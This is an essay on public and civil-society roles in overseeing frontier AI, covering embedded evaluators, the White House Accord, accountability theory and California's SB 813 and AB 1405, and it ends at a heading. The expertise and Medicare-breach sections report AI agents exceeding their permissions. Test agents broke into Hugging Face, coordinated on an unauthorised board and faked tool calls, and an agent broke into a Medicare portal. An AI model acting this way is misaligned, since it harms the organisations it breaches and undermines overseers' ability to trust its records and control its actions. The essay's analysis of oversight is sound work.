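# Civil society and citizen roles in AI oversight, and how oversight bodies can be held to public preferences

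## AI oversight bodies and what it means for them to answer to the public

An AI oversight body is an organisation, public or private, that sets rules for AI systems or checks whether developers follow them. Some are government offices with legal powers, some are research nonprofits, and one is a panel of forty experts appointed by the United Nations General Assembly. Most of the debate about them concerns frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose models, which a handful of companies build. The public elects none of these bodies, and much of what they see is secret. Ordinary people might be able to help set or check the rules, either directly or through civil society organisations (consumer associations, unions, rights groups and other non-profits). Whether they can depends largely on who does this work now and who gets to hear the findings.

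### Who oversees frontier AI at the end of 2026

AI companies test their own models, and for some years they have also let outside researchers test models before release. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that every frontier company give a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access". These embedded evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Amodei likened the arrangement to bank supervision and committed Anthropic to it unilaterally, in a passage reprinted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made the same pledge within hours.

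Anthropic has so far gone further in carrying this out. On 15 October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had started work with employee-like access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has weaker terms and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

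Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, the consultancy it named as its first embedded evaluator, while nonprofits in its pilots would use their own funds. METR can probably afford to do so, since in August it reported around $71 million in new funding commitments over six months. Accenture also runs a joint business group with Anthropic, the kind of tie that a group of evaluators had argued against in an open letter.

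OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research will place six people at the company for four months to study whether models try to subvert the controls on them, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will study the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and Transluce, another nonprofit, will study its alignment tests. The fourth, Goodfire, works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* supports this conclusion, stating that its access is not comparable to an employee's. One researcher told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't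 be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

On 29 September, some weeks before OpenAI named its assessors, President Trump and the leaders of six companies (Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists four layers of control: internal monitoring, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and, at the top, an independent board committee that receives the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not agree on a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. On 3 December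 the companies met officials and set deadlines of 31 December 2026 for an external auditor and, if all goes to plan, 31 January 2027 for a first compliance review by the board committee, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI already counts its four assessors towards its commitments, so they may also serve as its auditors under the Accord.

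Governments also employ testers directly. The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the science ministry, and its American counterpart, called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation since 2025, is part of the Commerce Department. Both depend on developers' consent. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*, about a 2024 test, describes voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. In June 2026 Trump added a scheme under which federal agencies vet a new model's national security risks for up to a month before release. Newsday reported that this scheme is also voluntary. The National Security Agency will use a secret benchmark to decide which models count as frontier models, according to Heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*.

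The EU AI Office has much stronger powers. It is a department of the European Commission, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to use the EU's AI Act to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025, neither of which carries out inspections. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty members, who serve in a personal capacity and write a yearly report on the evidence about non-military AI, without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where governments discuss that report and many other topics, with companies, academics and civil society organisations also attending. The Assembly scheduled the Dialogue's first two sessions for Geneva in July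 2026 and New York in 2027.

| Body | Who appoints it | Who pays | Who receives its findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic for Accenture; nonprofits use their own funds | Anthropic; the public, after redactions or with approval |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers computing costs | OpenAI and a board committee; the public, after redactions |
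| UK and US institutes | The national government | Taxpayers | The government and the developer; the public sees what the institutes publish |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | EU budget | European Commission |
| UN scientific panel | General Assembly, on the Secretary-General's recommendation | UN resources and voluntary contributions | The Global Dialogue and the General Assembly |
| Accord auditors | Each company | Each company | A committee of the company's board |

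### What accountability requires

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. This is narrower than everyday usage, in which people call an institution "accountable" for almost anything they approve of. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The three stages of this relation are information, debate and consequences. The forum can be a parliament, a court, an inspectorate, a professional body or a group of citizens. Publishing a report does not by itself meet this definition, because readers have no right to an answer and cannot impose consequences.

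Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI are a good test case because the terms are public. OpenAI is the actor in this case. From early December, the assessors can use a handful of models, including at least one internal to the company, and read the raw chains of thought, which are the working text a model writes before it answers. They can also review selected alignment tests and a large number of transcripts. They may ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. The assessors therefore get information, though OpenAI controls the supply. The terms also allow for debate, because Transluce can take a dispute to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

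The arrangement provides few consequences. Transluce cannot order a change or delay a release. It can publish its findings, but OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish anything about internal-only models. The only forum that receives the full report and can act on it is the Safety and Security Committee, which has authority to hold back a release but is a committee of the foundation that controls OpenAI. The public gets the redacted version and has no standing to question anyone about it.

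Transluce, considered as the actor, has promised to disclose what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This is useful because readers can discount the findings accordingly. But OpenAI approves the individual staff members, and no outside forum can require Transluce to explain a lenient conclusion. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, which predates the embedding, acknowledges the same limit in METR's own work and states that METR does not intend to claim that it provides "meaningful oversight or accountability".

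Anthropic defends embedding on the grounds that some safety information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so evaluators must look at it on the public's behalf. That seems a fair reason for having a forum smaller than the whole public, but it does not explain why the company should pick the forum.

### From the public to the developer

Representative democracies normally address this problem through delegation. Voters elect a legislature, which passes a statute and assigns an agency to enforce it. The agency appoints or approves auditors, who examine developers.

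**public → legislature → agency → auditor → developer**

At each link in the chain of delegation, someone gives a task to someone else, who should then explain what they did. The person given the task knows more about it and may want something different, so what the public wanted can be lost at several points.

Elections can fail to convey what the public wants from AI oversight, because a vote also covers taxes, war and hospitals. Public opinion on AI itself is easier to measure than to act on. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, reports that nearly 8 in 10 Americans think it urgent for the government to pursue AI regulation, but that there is little consensus on how to do it or whom to trust with it. These results give legislators little guidance on what to do.

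When public preferences are lost between legislature and agency, the reason is often that agencies don't follow through. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of public records that could verify implementation for fewer than 40% of 45 federal AI requirements, though some agencies may have complied without leaving a public record. The paper's own study of North Carolina found that the state directs its agencies to notify people whom its AI systems may affect. The same document says that it creates no enforceable right, so people who aren't notified can't use it to hold the agency to that duty.

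The link between agency and auditor is vulnerable to capture, in which an overseer drifts towards the interests of those it oversees. Gyges quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre which hosts some of them. He adds that METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic cannot revoke. Social ties don't prove bias, and they are hard to avoid in a small field. The point about revocable authority is harder to answer, and it undermines Amodei's comparison with bank supervision, because a bank cannot revoke its supervisor's authority.

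The last link is from auditor to developer. Redactions and refused requests weaken it somewhat, but the choice of standard may weaken it more. Landemore and Tang object that the labs engage the evaluators and also define the risk thresholds the evaluators judge them against. An auditor could then truthfully report that a company had met a standard most people would reject if asked.

For frontier models in the United States, the middle of the chain of accountability is mostly missing. The Accord is not a law, no agency appoints its auditors, and their reports go only to a company board. According to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, the signatories allowed that the measures might later be written into law or regulation.

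### Three jobs for a public body, and how much power comes with them

"Public oversight of AI" can mean setting the rules, auditing the developers or reviewing the auditors, and people who can do one of these jobs well may not be able to do the others.

Setting rules means deciding which risks are tolerable, who should bear them and what evidence a developer must produce. Rose proposes that the public define values and priorities and that experts handle the technical implementation. This division is attractive, but the two roles may overlap. For example, limiting how much help a model may give an amateur working with pathogens requires both a value judgement and a way to measure that help, and whoever writes the test makes part of the value judgement.

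Auditing developers takes technical skill, access to unreleased models and the ability to keep secrets, but reviewing the auditors takes less of each. A reviewer would read the contracts and conflict-of-interest disclosures, count the refused requests and redactions, and check whether the company fixed what the auditor found. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, created in 2002, does this kind of review in American accounting by inspecting the firms that audit listed companies. California's SB 813 would apply a related idea to AI by having the state designate private auditors.

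For now, AI evaluators largely write their own standards. The main one, AEF-1, comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association that evaluators belong to. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He also argues that donors to an evaluator may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that the standard cannot stop a company from using future access to pressure evaluators. He uses a hypothetical example, so he identifies gaps in the standard but does not show that anyone has distorted a report. A reviewer from outside the profession would still be likely to ask about those gaps.

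Citizens can have a role in oversight without having power over the result. Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on citizen participation in its urban programmes, wrote about this difference in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969). Her ladder has eight rungs. The bottom two (manipulation and therapy) only look like participation. Arnstein called the next three (informing, consultation and placation) tokenism, because people may hear and be heard, or even get a few seats on a board, but officials keep the decision. On the top three (partnership, delegated power and citizen control), citizens can bargain over the decision or make it themselves. She granted that the scheme is a simplification, since members of the public disagree among themselves, and so do the powerful.

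Publishing an evaluator's redacted report on a website is an example of informing the public. The Super Intelligence Force, an interagency group that Trump announced on 4 October, looks like consultation. Crowell & Moring write that it will coordinate with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and others, and report within 120 days. A citizens' panel would share power if a regulator needed its consent before changing a risk threshold. Gaikwad and colleagues place most participatory AI efforts on the informing and consulting rungs. The ladder measures participation, while Bovens's definition concerns accountability, and either can exist without the other. A company can consult thousands of people without owing any of them an explanation, and the public may only be watching when a court holds a company to account.

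Six positions compete over how the public should come into this work:

- Experts in public agencies should set and enforce the rules, because elected governments can appoint them, fund them and dismiss them.
- Private auditors should examine developers under a licence that the state grants and can take away.
- Civil society organisations should hold seats on oversight bodies, since they have the staff and the memory to speak for affected people year after year.
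- Citizens chosen by lot should hear the evidence, deliberate and say which risks are acceptable.
- AI companies should consult the public themselves, because they can build the answers into their models without waiting for a law.
- Outsiders should be free to audit AI systems without the developer's permission, and anyone whom a system harms should have a right to complain and to get a reasoned answer.

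## The case for experts who answer to elected governments

Governments already use the chain of delegation to regulate dangerous technologies such as aircraft and new drugs. Government specialists check whether companies comply, and people with a grievance can go to court. Supporters of this position want to extend that system to frontier AI before anyone creates a new institution.

A committee of British MPs has proposed one version of this arrangement, summarised in Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, because they answer to Parliament. The AI Security Institute would give ministers technical evidence. A separate regulator would enforce the resulting rules, with power to pause high-risk training, block a release or suspend a service. The MPs had heard that companies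 apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them.

### Why elections matter

AI rules burden people who never agreed to them. Banning a type of training run costs the developer money and may delay a useful product, while a permissive rule leaves everyone exposed to the remaining risk. According to the mandate argument, only people whom voters can remove should make such choices. Every adult citizen has one vote, and elections recur, so a government that gets the trade-off wrong can lose office over it. A consumer association answers to its members and funders. A member of a citizens' assembly is chosen by lottery and leaves when it ends, so people who dislike the result can't vote her out. On this view, the association and the assembly member may advise, but they have no authority over people who didn't choose them.

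Politicians tend to share this view. When Australia's parliament set up a joint committee on AI in August 2026, Hastie, Duniam and Violi (2026), in *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, claimed the task for "the Commonwealth Parliament". All three belong to the opposition, which had proposed the committee.

AI has usually been one minor issue among many in elections, but this may be changing. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes the American midterm elections of November 2026 as something of a referendum on data centres and AI regulation. Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, took them as a sign that AI companies without "social licence" will lack community support. If a politician adjusts his own policy after seeing voters punish someone else, he is responding to elections as the argument predicts.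 Elections are still a crude signal, since voters cannot indicate on a ballot where a risk threshold should lie.

Juries are a difficult case for the mandate argument because their members are chosen by lottery, nobody can dismiss them for their verdict, and the verdict is binding. A defender can answer that a legislature created the jury, defined its task and can abolish it. But a legislature could do the same for a citizens' assembly on AI, so the argument permits more than its supporters sometimes suggest. It rules out a lottery-chosen body that claims authority of its own, but allows a parliament to delegate some of its authority to one.

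### Why expertise matters

In July 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) describes the outside assessment that followed. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. Roughly 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained faked tool calls, which made it look as though an agent had run a different command from the one it ran. Someone without training would probably have believed those records.

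This is good evidence that auditing takes rare skill, but it doesn't show that governments have that skill, since all three researchers worked for nonprofits. The British MPs acknowledged that the AI Security Institute's work depends on its access to talent. The head of the Australian Computer Society asked "Where are those people in the plan?" when Australia announced its plans for a regulator.

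Ter-Minassian (2025), in *Democratizing AI Governance*, draws on the French writer Étienne Klein to make a more philosophical version of the competence argument. Scientists establish facts by testing them, and a majority vote can't make a false claim true. Democracies give every voice equal weight, but science has to give more weight to people who know the subject. Her example is the COVID-19 pandemic, when epidemiologists' advice took precedence over public opinion on lockdowns. This example seems to me to support her argument less than she suggests.

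Epidemiologists could estimate how much a lockdown would slow infections, but elected governments made the political choice of how much schooling to give up in exchange. This arrangement is closer to the British committee's division between ministers and advisers than to rule by experts.

Opponents of binding citizens' assemblies on AI also argue that large parts of the public have misjudged technical risks such as those of vaccines, genetically modified crops and nuclear power. Supporters reply that those people had not been briefed, whereas assembly members are paid to spend days studying the evidence. The opponents' argument also applies to elected governments, which often follow public opinion. Germany's government closed the country's last nuclear reactors in 2023. Anyone who thinks that was a mistake has a reason to shield expert agencies from politicians as well as from the public,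 but the more a country does so, the weaker the agencies' electoral mandate becomes.

### How elected governments keep experts in check

Supporters of this position rely on five main tools to keep an agency answerable between elections.

**Legislative hearings** put ministers, officials or executives on the public record. In July 2026, British MPs questioned three ministers in a session published as the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). Legislators can also seek information that outside assessors could not get. After the Hugging Face attack, the US senator Josh Hawley sent Sam Altman 16 questions and a demand for documents, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. He complained that the assessors had been unable to query the internal model involved in 95% of the agents' attack activity.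 Such a letter has no legal force on its own, but a congressional committee can follow it with a subpoena.

Audit offices examine government agencies rather than the companies those agencies regulate. An auditor-general can demand an agency's files and report findings to the legislature, which can then question the officials responsible. An audit of an AI regulator might check whether it carried out the inspections required by its statute and acted on the results. Britain's National Audit Office is not allowed to question the merits of a policy, so it could criticise a regulator for failing to apply a risk threshold but not for choosing a bad one.

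**Notice-and-comment rulemaking** is the usual American procedure for writing regulations. The agency publishes a draft, anyone may send written comments, and the agency must address the significant ones when it issues the final rule. It doesn't have to agree with them. The procedure favours organisations that can pay people to read drafts and write long replies.

**Freedom-of-information requests** let anyone ask for government records, subject to exemptions. One release by Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet shows a consultancy arranging for officials to meet Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, in June 2025. Another, partly blacked out by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026), contains an email sharing OpenAI's draft plan for the launch of its Australian programme and asking for the department's suggestions. Such requests can reveal who has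 been talking to whom, but they cover only records the government holds.

**Judicial review** lets a court strike down a decision that exceeds the agency's powers or breaks the required procedure. American courts can also set aside a decision as "arbitrary" or "capricious". Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used automated income averaging to claim repayments from welfare recipients, shows both the value and the limits of judicial review. In 2019, after Deanna Amato challenged her debt, the government conceded in the Federal Court that it was unlawful. By then the scheme had run for years. The Parliament of Australia's *Final report* of a 2024 Senate inquiry into AI still called for a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to monitor them, both of which a royal commission on Robodebt had recommended.

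### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health statistics agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

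OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. Staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later. Zimmermann (2026) reports in *OpenAI breached Australian government site in June, PM Albanese reveals* that Albanese disclosed the breach later that month and told Altman of "Australia's extreme concern".

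A Senate inquiry into AI and data centres asked Altman and Dario Amodei to appear on 1 October. OpenAI and Anthropic said the invitation had come too late (Stan, 2026, *Altman and Amodei will skip Australia’s Senate inquiry on AI*). The senators cannot compel executives who are outside Australia to appear, according to *Альтман и Амодей пропустят слушания в Сенате Австралии по ИИ* (2026). OpenAI instead sent Kwon to the joint committee on AI, which questioned him in Sydney on 6 October.

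Kwon apologized to the committee and said that OpenAI had been wrong to wait until it understood more of the facts before contacting anyone. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also admitted the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI hadn't emailed. Australia's knowledge of the incident had therefore depended on the company's willingness to report it. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the committee that they would welcome mandatory incident reporting.

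Kwon also made commitments that MPs can hold OpenAI to. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), the company would notify affected organisations even when it had only partial information, and it was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* adds that the company now monitors training models in real time, and that it had told the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours.

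This was more than an earlier Senate committee had managed. TechRepublic's *Australia Views OpenAI, Meta, and Google LLMs as High Risk* reports that in 2024 the committee's members complained of "the disappointing avoidance of this committee's questions" by large technology companies. OpenAI had a stronger reason to cooperate in 2026, because it had to answer for a public breach and the government was considering new rules.

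The hearing had limits, however. Kwon gave his company's own account, and Anthropic based its assurance that it had found no similar breaches on a search of its own transcripts. Much of the government's part in the delay emerged only on 23 November, when a minister tabled nearly 100 pages of emails and texts at the request of another senator, Fatima Payman. They show that the prime minister's office and the national AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI's email.

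The committee also could not impose a penalty. When the MP Kate Chaney asked about the case during the October hearings, the federal police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation. The government commissioned a rapid review of the incident and accepted its 18 recommendations, but it has not published the full report. Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons.

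Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that on 12 October the joint committee wrote to Albanese with recommendations that included placing independent experts inside leading AI companies. On 10 November the government announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for refusing independent checks or failing to report incidents rapidly. The committee's final report made 46 recommendations, including a standing parliamentary committee on AI and evaluators with "employee-like access". Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) notes that none of the recommendations changes the law by itself.

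It is hard to say how much of this the committee caused. Albanese had promised national AI standards in July, before he knew of the breach. The government described its plans as aligned with the committee's letter, but his office had seen the letter first. The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reports that an adviser suggested changes to a draft and wrote "fine" beside some passages. Senator David Pocock said this served a political purpose, while the two co-chairs insisted that the committee was working independently. If ministers help to write the advice they receive, following it is weak evidence of parliamentary control.

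### Objections and replies

Many people don't trust their governments. Ter-Minassian cites a fall of roughly 20% in confidence in public bodies across OECD countries over two decades, and trust in national governments below 35% in many EU states. These figures are about government in general, so they are only indirect evidence about AI. A defender of government oversight could also argue that distrust is a reason to strengthen hearings, audits and courts, and that a private auditor or a citizens' assembly would have to earn trust too. That is fair, but it doesn't help a regulator whose rules people already doubt.

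A more damaging objection is that elected governments may not use their mandate to legislate, which leaves the public unprotected. Britain still has no frontier AI statute. In June 2026 a member of the House of Lords quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, calling the government's approach "increasingly out of step with public attitudes" (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 4th June 2026*, 2026). Australia's government abandoned its proposed mandatory guardrails in December 2025 and gave its new AI Safety Institute A$30 million but no statutory powers, according to IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*. It did not respond to the Senate's November 2024 AI report until April 2026 (Australian Government, 2026).

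Defenders can point out that Australia reversed course within a year and that the EU has already legislated. Some also think a slow start was sensible. Niloufer Selvadurai, a law professor at Macquarie University, welcomed the 2025 plan because it looked for gaps in existing law before adding to it. But Australia's new standards won't reach parliament until 2027, and the British MPs' proposals for a regulator have not been enacted.

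Agencies can also drift from their mandate after a legislature has acted. *Regulating AI without the people* (Alrawi, 2025) argues that industry groups such as DigitalEurope shaped the EU's AI Act while ordinary citizens and non-profits had little access to the process. It is an opinion piece, but its main example of official failure is well documented. The Dutch tax authorities used an algorithm that wrongly flagged families for childcare benefit fraud, and one single mother received a demand for €30,000. The Dutch data protection authority later found that the system had used nationality illegally. Public institutions therefore did expose the wrongdoing, but after families had been harmed. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and the prime minister's party came first in the election two months later.

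Australia's plan carries a similar risk of drift. The government wants AI companies to train models in the country, partly because officials believe this would give them "access and influence". It also intends the AI Safety Institute to assess those companies' models. The institute is part of the industry department, which had been discussing OpenAI's launch event with the company. A separate regulator, which the British MPs recommend for their own country, would reduce the conflict but would still depend on the institute's assessments. Moving the institute out of the department would address the conflict more directly.

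## The case for private auditors licensed by the state

People who can test frontier models are scarce, and many of them work outside government. Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, think governments should license them rather than compete to hire them. In *Regulatory Markets: The Future of AI Governance* (2023), they propose that elected governments decide what regulation must achieve and private regulators do the detailed work. California passed two laws in September 2026 that adopt part of this idea.

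### How a regulatory market works

Hadfield and Clark think the usual options both fail. Legislatures and agencies lack the technical knowledge to turn what the public wants into detailed rules. Industry has that knowledge, but when it regulates itself it doesn't have to answer to the public. A regulatory market divides the work as follows:

1. The government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
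2. Private organisations apply for a licence to regulate, and must show that their methods can secure those outcomes.
3. The law requires each developer to buy regulation from a licensed organisation, but lets the developer choose which one.
4. The private regulators write the detailed requirements, inspect their clients and compete for business.
5. The government checks the results, and it can suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator whose clients miss the outcomes.

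Suppose a legislature decided that no public AI model may help an amateur break into a hospital's computers. One regulator might try to get such help from each model before release. Another might monitor how customers use the model afterwards. The government wouldn't have to choose between these methods, but it would have to find out whether amateurs were still using the models to attack hospitals.

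There is a partial precedent in the legal profession of England and Wales, where a public board oversees several approved regulators of lawyers.

Competition gives private regulators a reason to find cheaper and better tests, but also a reason to be lenient, because the developers who hire them may prefer a regulator that finds little. The design therefore depends heavily on how well the government checks the regulators. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) used game theory to model how governments should reward private regulators. If a government pays them only for catching unsafe behaviour, developers learn to adjust their behaviour to how closely they are being watched, and regulators lose their reason to improve. They recommend rewarding regulators by default and withholding the reward from any that missed something they should have caught. A government can do this only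 if it can find out what a regulator missed.

Public preferences enter a regulatory market mainly when the government sets outcomes and when it grants or revokes licences. Supporters can fairly call this an advantage, because voters and legislators can debate how many deaths from self-driving cars are tolerable without knowing how the cars' sensors work. But if the government sets a vague outcome, such as "reasonable safety", the private regulators, whom developers pay, will decide how much risk is acceptable.

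Accident rates are a convenient example because cars make millions of trips. The worst outcomes that people fear from frontier AI are rare or have never happened, so a year without a catastrophe is weak evidence that a regulator did its job. The government would have to judge regulators by substitutes such as test results, and choosing good tests takes much of the expertise that the market was meant to supply. The market would also have only five or six frontier developers as customers, so a regulator that lost one would lose a large part of its possible income.

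### How California's SB 813 lost its commission

An early version of SB 813, by the state senator Jerry McNerney, would have given private bodies more power than the final law does. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would have designated private organisations to certify AI models, and certification would have given a developer a defence against lawsuits over injuries. A later version weakened that defence to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to rebut.

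By 16 June 2026, the bill instead proposed a seven-member California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission. Its members would be two representatives of AI businesses (one large and one small), an academic with experience in AI safety, one representative each for civil society and workers, the president of the state accountancy board and the attorney general. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on 1 July, the commission would write two kinds of standard: a minimum compliance standard to test whether a system met state law, and an advanced safety standard to test whether it went substantially further. Specially qualified auditors called independent verification organisations (IVOs) would apply the advanced standards.

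The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation that supported the bill, said California would set "desired public-interest outcomes" and accredited experts would verify whether AI systems achieved them, a description close to Hadfield and Clark's. Encode, an AI advocacy group, worried that the governor would appoint too many of the commissioners. McNerney agreed to let the speaker of the Assembly choose the civil society member and a Senate committee choose the worker member.

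The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) shows that the law Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September has no commission, so none of these people took a seat.

| | Bill as amended on 16 June 2026 | Law signed on 9 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the scheme | A commission within the Business and Consumer Services Agency | The Government Operations Agency |
| Civil society and workers | One seat each | The agency consults "as appropriate" |
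| Standards for AI systems | The commission writes minimum and advanced standards | The agency considers existing standards when it sets criteria for IVOs |
| Working groups | Stakeholders give input on standards | Members must include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts |

The duty to consult is weak. The agency must consult "as appropriate" with any of nine categories of people and organisations, one of which covers consumer, labour and civil society groups together. It could meet this duty while hearing mostly from companies and auditors. The working groups may include consumer advocates or union officials, but the law guarantees places only to engineers and safety experts. The enacted wording is slightly stronger than the June bill, which only permitted the commission to consult outside groups, but civil society and workers lost a vote.

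The enacted law also drops the step in which the state sets outcomes. An organisation applying to become an IVO proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods, and the agency judges whether it has the expertise to use them. Two IVOs could therefore satisfy the agency while disagreeing about how much risk is acceptable. The agency must, however, report to legislators on the working groups' findings, and each IVO must send them a yearly account of its methods and of relevant changes in its funding, with redactions where necessary.

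It isn't clear why the commission disappeared. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, called the law a "voluntary flexible framework" and didn't mention the change. Business groups had objected to the commission. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that no seven people could know enough to set standards for medicine, transport, finance and everything else that uses AI. It also complained that the bill didn't specify whether the standards would go through notice and comment.

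The Assembly committee took these objections seriously and suggested folding the commission more fully into the agency, or having working groups draft individual standards. The final law gives the work to an agency advised by working groups, so the Chamber's objections may well have contributed to the change. Legislators were also trying to avoid creating two overlapping commissions, because another bill proposed one on online safety. They could have addressed both concerns without removing the public's representatives altogether, since an agency can have an advisory board with seats reserved for them.

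### California regulates auditors but doesn't require audits

Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. From 1 January 2029, nobody in California may sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering with the Government Operations Agency, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq. A covered audit examines the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. Unlike registration, IVO status under SB 813 is an optional higher credential.

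AB 1405 has fairly strict independence rules. An auditor can't accept an audit if a financial, business or employment interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. It also can't review its own earlier work or assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, held material responsibility at the client for the matter under audit. These rules close some of the gaps that Bak-Coleman found in the evaluators' own standard, AEF-1. They directly cover many recent jobs at the client, and a pending job offer could count as an employment interest.

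Auditors must also keep their reports and supporting documents for ten years. Each report has to describe the audit's limits, the problems the auditor found and how the company should fix them. If the agency confirms a violation, it can remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

However, neither law requires developers to hire an auditor, and SB 813 states this explicitly. The main incentive to hire one arises in lawsuits over harm from an AI system, where a court may treat the fact that the company was audited as relevant but not conclusive. Mondaq's summary suggests that this could help the company. A company that expects a bad result may still decide that it is safer not to be audited.

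CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, as saying that industry can't be left to "grade its own homework". A developer that ignores both laws can still assess its own work.

There is a reasonable case for regulating auditors before requiring audits. The Assembly committee lists several earlier California bills that would have required independent audits of AI systems. Legislators removed the requirement from some before passing them, including one that Newsom then vetoed. Business groups objected to AB 1405, arguing that the AI auditing profession was "virtually non-existent" and had no common standards. That objection would be harder to make against a future audit mandate if California had already created a register, professional rules and a credential for auditors. But until audits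 are required, voluntary demand may not support many firms.

On 18 September, Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26 to build on the laws, after a series of incidents in which AI agents had attacked outside organisations. It brings the deadline for publishing IVO criteria forward from January 2028 to 1 May 2027 and calls for key work on the register by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. The order didn't make audits compulsory, but it asked state agencies and outside experts to recommend, by 16 November, whether the law should require auditors inside frontier companies, outside verification of their safety filings and an emergency shutdown mechanism.

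### Compulsory audits in Illinois and New York City

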